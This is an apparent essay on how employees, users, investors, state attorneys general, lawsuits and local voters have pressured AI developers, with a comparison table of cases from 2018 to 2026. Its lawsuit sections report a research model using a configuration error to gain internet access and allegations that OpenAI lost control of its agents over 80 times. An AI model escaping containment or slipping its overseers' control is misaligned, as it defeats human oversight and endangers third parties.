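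The letter's signatories made no demands of their employers and threatened no action. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that staff at nearly a dozen firms signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. A letter signed by company leaders puts little pressure on them. It may have made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown in public, but two months later President Trump rejected the idea.

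Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman promised the same. The timing suggests that the resignation helped, but the July break-in and the letter had already put both men under pressure. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit that autumn and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

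An employee can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a team that tests whether safety methods hold up. He publicly estimated the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Anthropic deserves credit for letting him say so and keep his job, but this also means the company can carry on despite such a warning.

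Employees' statements may have more effect in court, since a company can't easily dismiss insiders as uninformed. When Florida asked a judge in September to restrict OpenAI, its lawyers quoted Coxon's resignation, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). They also quoted Pachocki and Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board who had said the company was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

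Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams. The delay is a real sacrifice, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of it was due to pressure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks people should judge the company by its lobbying instead. He points out that the only federal bill it had promoted was the October draft, which contained little of what Amodei was now asking for.

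### Users who complain or leave

Users' fastest victory concerned a chatbot's personality. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm manner and complained, and the next day Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

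Users' complaints were spoiling an important launch for OpenAI, and restoring GPT-4o was cheap. Cancelled subscriptions were probably a smaller threat. If 100,000 people stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, less than 0.2% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. It is unclear whether the users' victory was good for safety. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and families later sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged suicides.

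Users can sometimes influence a developer's contracts as well as its product features. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military work, just after the government had broken with Anthropic over similar work. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI kept the contract but added terms against domestic surveillance of Americans.

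In other cases the people who objected had never chosen to use the product. Three cases show how much depends on who is complaining:

- **Recall.** In May 2024 Microsoft announced a Windows feature that would regularly save images of whatever was on a user's screen. Security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data. Within three weeks Microsoft made the feature optional and promised stronger encryption, and days later it postponed the launch. Recall reached the general public in April 2025, about ten months late and with those protections.
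- **Sora.** OpenAI launched its video app on 30 September 2025 under a policy that left copyright owners to object if they didn't want their characters used. Three days later, Altman promised them more control, closer to asking permission first. Film studios can afford long lawsuits, so OpenAI had good reason to listen. In March 2026 it announced that it would close the app.
- **Grok.** Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and British and Californian officials opened investigations. The social network X first limited the feature to paying users, then said on 14 January that Grok's account there would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce such images in February.

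The women in the Grok images had a stronger moral claim than the studios but much less money, and they had to wait for governments to act. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT also worked because a regulator could enforce it.

### Investors, boards and public-purpose companies

Investors could in principle insist on caution by voting for different directors or refusing to provide more money, but few can do so in practice. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. Court filings showed in 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat. At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21% of shareholder votes supported a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and even a majority would not have bound the company.

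Investors also tend to want faster growth. In 2023 Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, offered to hire the company's staff. This made the staff's threat to leave credible, which helped defeat a board that was supposed to put humanity's interests first. The directors had all the formal power they needed, but they explained little, and if the staff had left, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

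A board can also reverse a decision under government pressure. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a personal scandal that raised security concerns. Lau and colleagues report that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days. The board first said it did not intend to bring him back, but it did so after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

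Some developers have adopted legal structures meant to bind them to a public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital that suffers an attack can't. The shareholders must also own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

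Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger safeguard because its trustees, who own no shares in the company, can appoint a majority of the directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. The trust also can't stop employees from leaving if a board it appointed blocks a release that most employees want.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

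The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained stronger conditions because OpenAI needed to avoid a court challenge to its restructuring. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit parent would no longer control. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both attorneys general could have sued to stop the plan because they have a duty to protect charitable assets. Part of a $40 billion investment depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of 2025, so even a delay would have been expensive.

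Charities, academics and former employees urged both officials to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would stay in control. In September the two attorneys general used their review to press the board for better safety measures after reports of suicides linked to chatbots, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They let the revised plan go ahead in October on several conditions:

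- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes in its governance.

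The third condition gives people other than the chief executive the power to stop a release. Both attorneys general who negotiated the agreement are elected, so some voters can remove them. But they reached the agreement in private, and the people who can stop a release still belong to OpenAI. At first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions, alongside commitments on safety and the proper use of charitable assets. That promise helps the state's economy but doesn't make a model safer. The agreement also didn't prevent the incidents of May to July 2026, although the safety committee's oversight covers development as well as release.

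### The lawsuits of 2026

Attorneys general and campaign groups have since asked courts to restrict AI development directly. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June over alleged harm to children and deception about ChatGPT's safety. On 28 September he asked for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. In effect, the court would be imposing a licensing requirement on a single company. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law he relied on provides for statewide orders, and OpenAI doesn't train its models only in Florida. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

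OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed this request, so the request can't have caused the pause. The pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, two outside safety groups had reported further weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the groups had not checked the fixes. Florida had wanted an independent party to approve the safeguards, but OpenAI made the decision itself.

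Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, over harm to children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2 billion suit over children's safety (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). These cases start from injuries that a jury can understand, which may help the states win money, but it is harder to see how harm to a teenager from a chatbot justifies control over AI research.

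On 12 November Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups want a judge in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which private groups can use only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from AI. California's highest court has accepted that kind of loss before, but the companies will probably contest the claim. At the start of December, the case was three weeks old.

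California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue under the same law without showing that the state suffered a loss. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and removed protections while testing models. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

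California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers a whole community. A court can order a company to end a nuisance and repair the damage, so the state doesn't need to wait for a catastrophe. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. The penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted only the 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians. No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November.

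Slowness is a serious weakness of such suits. A California county sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000, partly for public nuisance, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Judges can grant temporary orders much faster, but many will hesitate to halt a major industry before a trial.

California has its own conflict of interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the funding helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a state this dependent on the industry may prefer a settlement to a court order that drives a developer out of the state.

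Paying damages doesn't necessarily change what a company releases. Authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate libraries won a settlement of about $1.5 billion in 2025. They expected about $3,000 per book, 2% of the legal maximum, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*. The judge had already found that training on copyrighted books was fair use, and Anthropic's models stayed on the market.

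### Refusing to host a data centre

Local voters have no say over a model, but they can refuse sites for the data centres used to train and run it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them.

Local votes on data centres are binding, unlike most consultations about AI. But a ban can't target dangerous releases, because a data centre that streams films affects a town in much the same way as one that trains a frontier model. Companies can also move their projects. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project linked to Amazon. Residents' opposition led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needed much less water, but the project continued outside the city limits.

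If half of all towns refused data centers, a developer that needed ten sites would have to apply to about 20 towns. That would take time and money, but it would limit total computing power only if suitable sites were scarce or whole states joined in. Developers could also build abroad. Local refusals could slow the development of all models somewhat, whether safe or dangerous, but wouldn't make any of them safer.

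### Does pressure work better on products?

| Case | Demand | Lever | What changed | How fast | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End military work | Letter, resignations | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons | 2 months | Weapons rule: until 2025 |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Protect personal data | Regulator's order | Privacy notices, age checks | 4 weeks | Service stayed open |
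| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training stronger models for 6 months | Public signatures | No developer paused as asked | – | – |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Bring back Altman | Staff threat to leave | Altman returned; three directors left | 5 days | Yes |
| OpenAI's exit contracts, 2024 | Let former staff criticise | Press, former staff | OpenAI dropped the threat to their shares | 1 week | No known reversal |
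| Recall, 2024 | Protect stored screen images | Security researchers, press | Delay, encryption, off by default | 3 weeks | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Restore the model | User complaints | OpenAI restored it for subscribers | 1 day | 6 months |
| Sora, 2025 | Ask copyright owners first | Threat of lawsuits | Promise of more control | 3 days | App closed in 2026 |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Keep the non-profit in control | Power to contest the plan | Control kept; safety conditions | 5 months for control, 10 for the rest | In force |
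| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Stop sexualised images | Blocks, investigations | Limits on editing | About 2 weeks | Only partly effective |
| OpenAI's military contract, 2026 | Cancel it | Users leaving | Terms on surveillance | Days | Contract continued |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Build tools for slowing AI | Staff signatures | Company support | 1 day | No such system yet |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Act responsibly | Publicity | Perhaps the promise of outside evaluators | Days | Too early to tell |
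| Florida's suit, 2026 | Outside approval of new models | Court order | Nothing yet | – | Pending in mid-November |
| Public Citizen's suit, 2026 | Halt new models | Court order | Nothing yet | – | Filed 12 November |
| California's suit, 2026 | Safer testing | Court order, penalties | Nothing yet | – | Filed 16 November |
| Data-centre votes, 2026 | Keep them out | Local law | Local restrictions | At the vote | Too early to tell |

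Most of the quick successes concern product features. Anyone could check whether Grok still undressed people in images, and Microsoft could encrypt Recall's data without falling behind in AI. A developer that agreed to slow down frontier development would risk falling behind, and nobody could point to a catastrophe that the slowdown had prevented.

But visibility doesn't explain every result. GPT-4o's second retirement was as visible as the first, but the protest against it failed. The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring concerned catastrophic risk, and few users would ever notice them, yet the attorneys general secured them because they could hold up a deal worth billions.

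A company probably gives in when resisting would cost more than conceding. Suppose a protest would cost a company $30 million. The company would agree to a feature change that costs $10 million, but not to a pause that costs $5 billion. A 10% chance of a court order costing $60 billion has an expected cost of $6 billion, which is more than the cost of the pause. A lawsuit can therefore influence a developer well before any ruling if the company thinks the judge might grant the order.

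The comparison is also premature for the newest cases. Most of the product disputes are over, while the suits against frontier development are weeks or months old. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt, and no leading developer complied. Three years later, Anthropic delayed its own training by six weeks. Early protest may have contributed to that change in attitude, but no one can measure how much.

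### How often does feedback stop a system?

News reports tend to cover dramatic victories and defeats, so the cases in the table can't show how often pressure works. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Feedback from users, campaigners, experts or journalists contributed to 45 of these (48 by another count in the same paper), and legal concerns to 37 or 38.

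This suggests that outsiders matter in about half of publicly known abandonments, not that they succeed half the time. The study doesn't count how many of the other 2,018 entries drew similar criticism. If half of them did, critics objected to about 1,050 systems and developers abandoned about 45 of those, a success rate of roughly 4%. That rate would exclude cases in which the developer fixed the problem and kept the system, as Microsoft did with Recall.

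The abandonments often came late or didn't last. In 85% of the 91 cases, the organisation had already put the system into use, which would be too late for a frontier model with open weights. Chappidi and Singh also excluded many apparent successes because the system came back into use. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued using them in Pittsburgh.

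Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI, to find projects that never reached the news. Respondents described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but didn't. Stakeholder feedback was a factor in 6 of the 12 and a reason for concern in 2 of the 5. So few cases give no sign that feedback determined whether a system was abandoned. Technical difficulties came up most often, in 14 of the 17 cases, while ethical concerns came up in 3. In one of the projects that went ahead, a worker warned that the system would invent facts, but the client wanted AI anyway.

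Neither sample provides much evidence about frontier developers, which have far more money than most of these organisations and so are less likely to drop a model because of its cost. Some successful pressure on them also goes unreported. The public knows that OpenAI's employees objected to the first draft of its Preparedness Framework only because William Saunders later wrote about it. Public protest probably works less often than published cases suggest, but those cases may also omit much of what employees achieve before a release.
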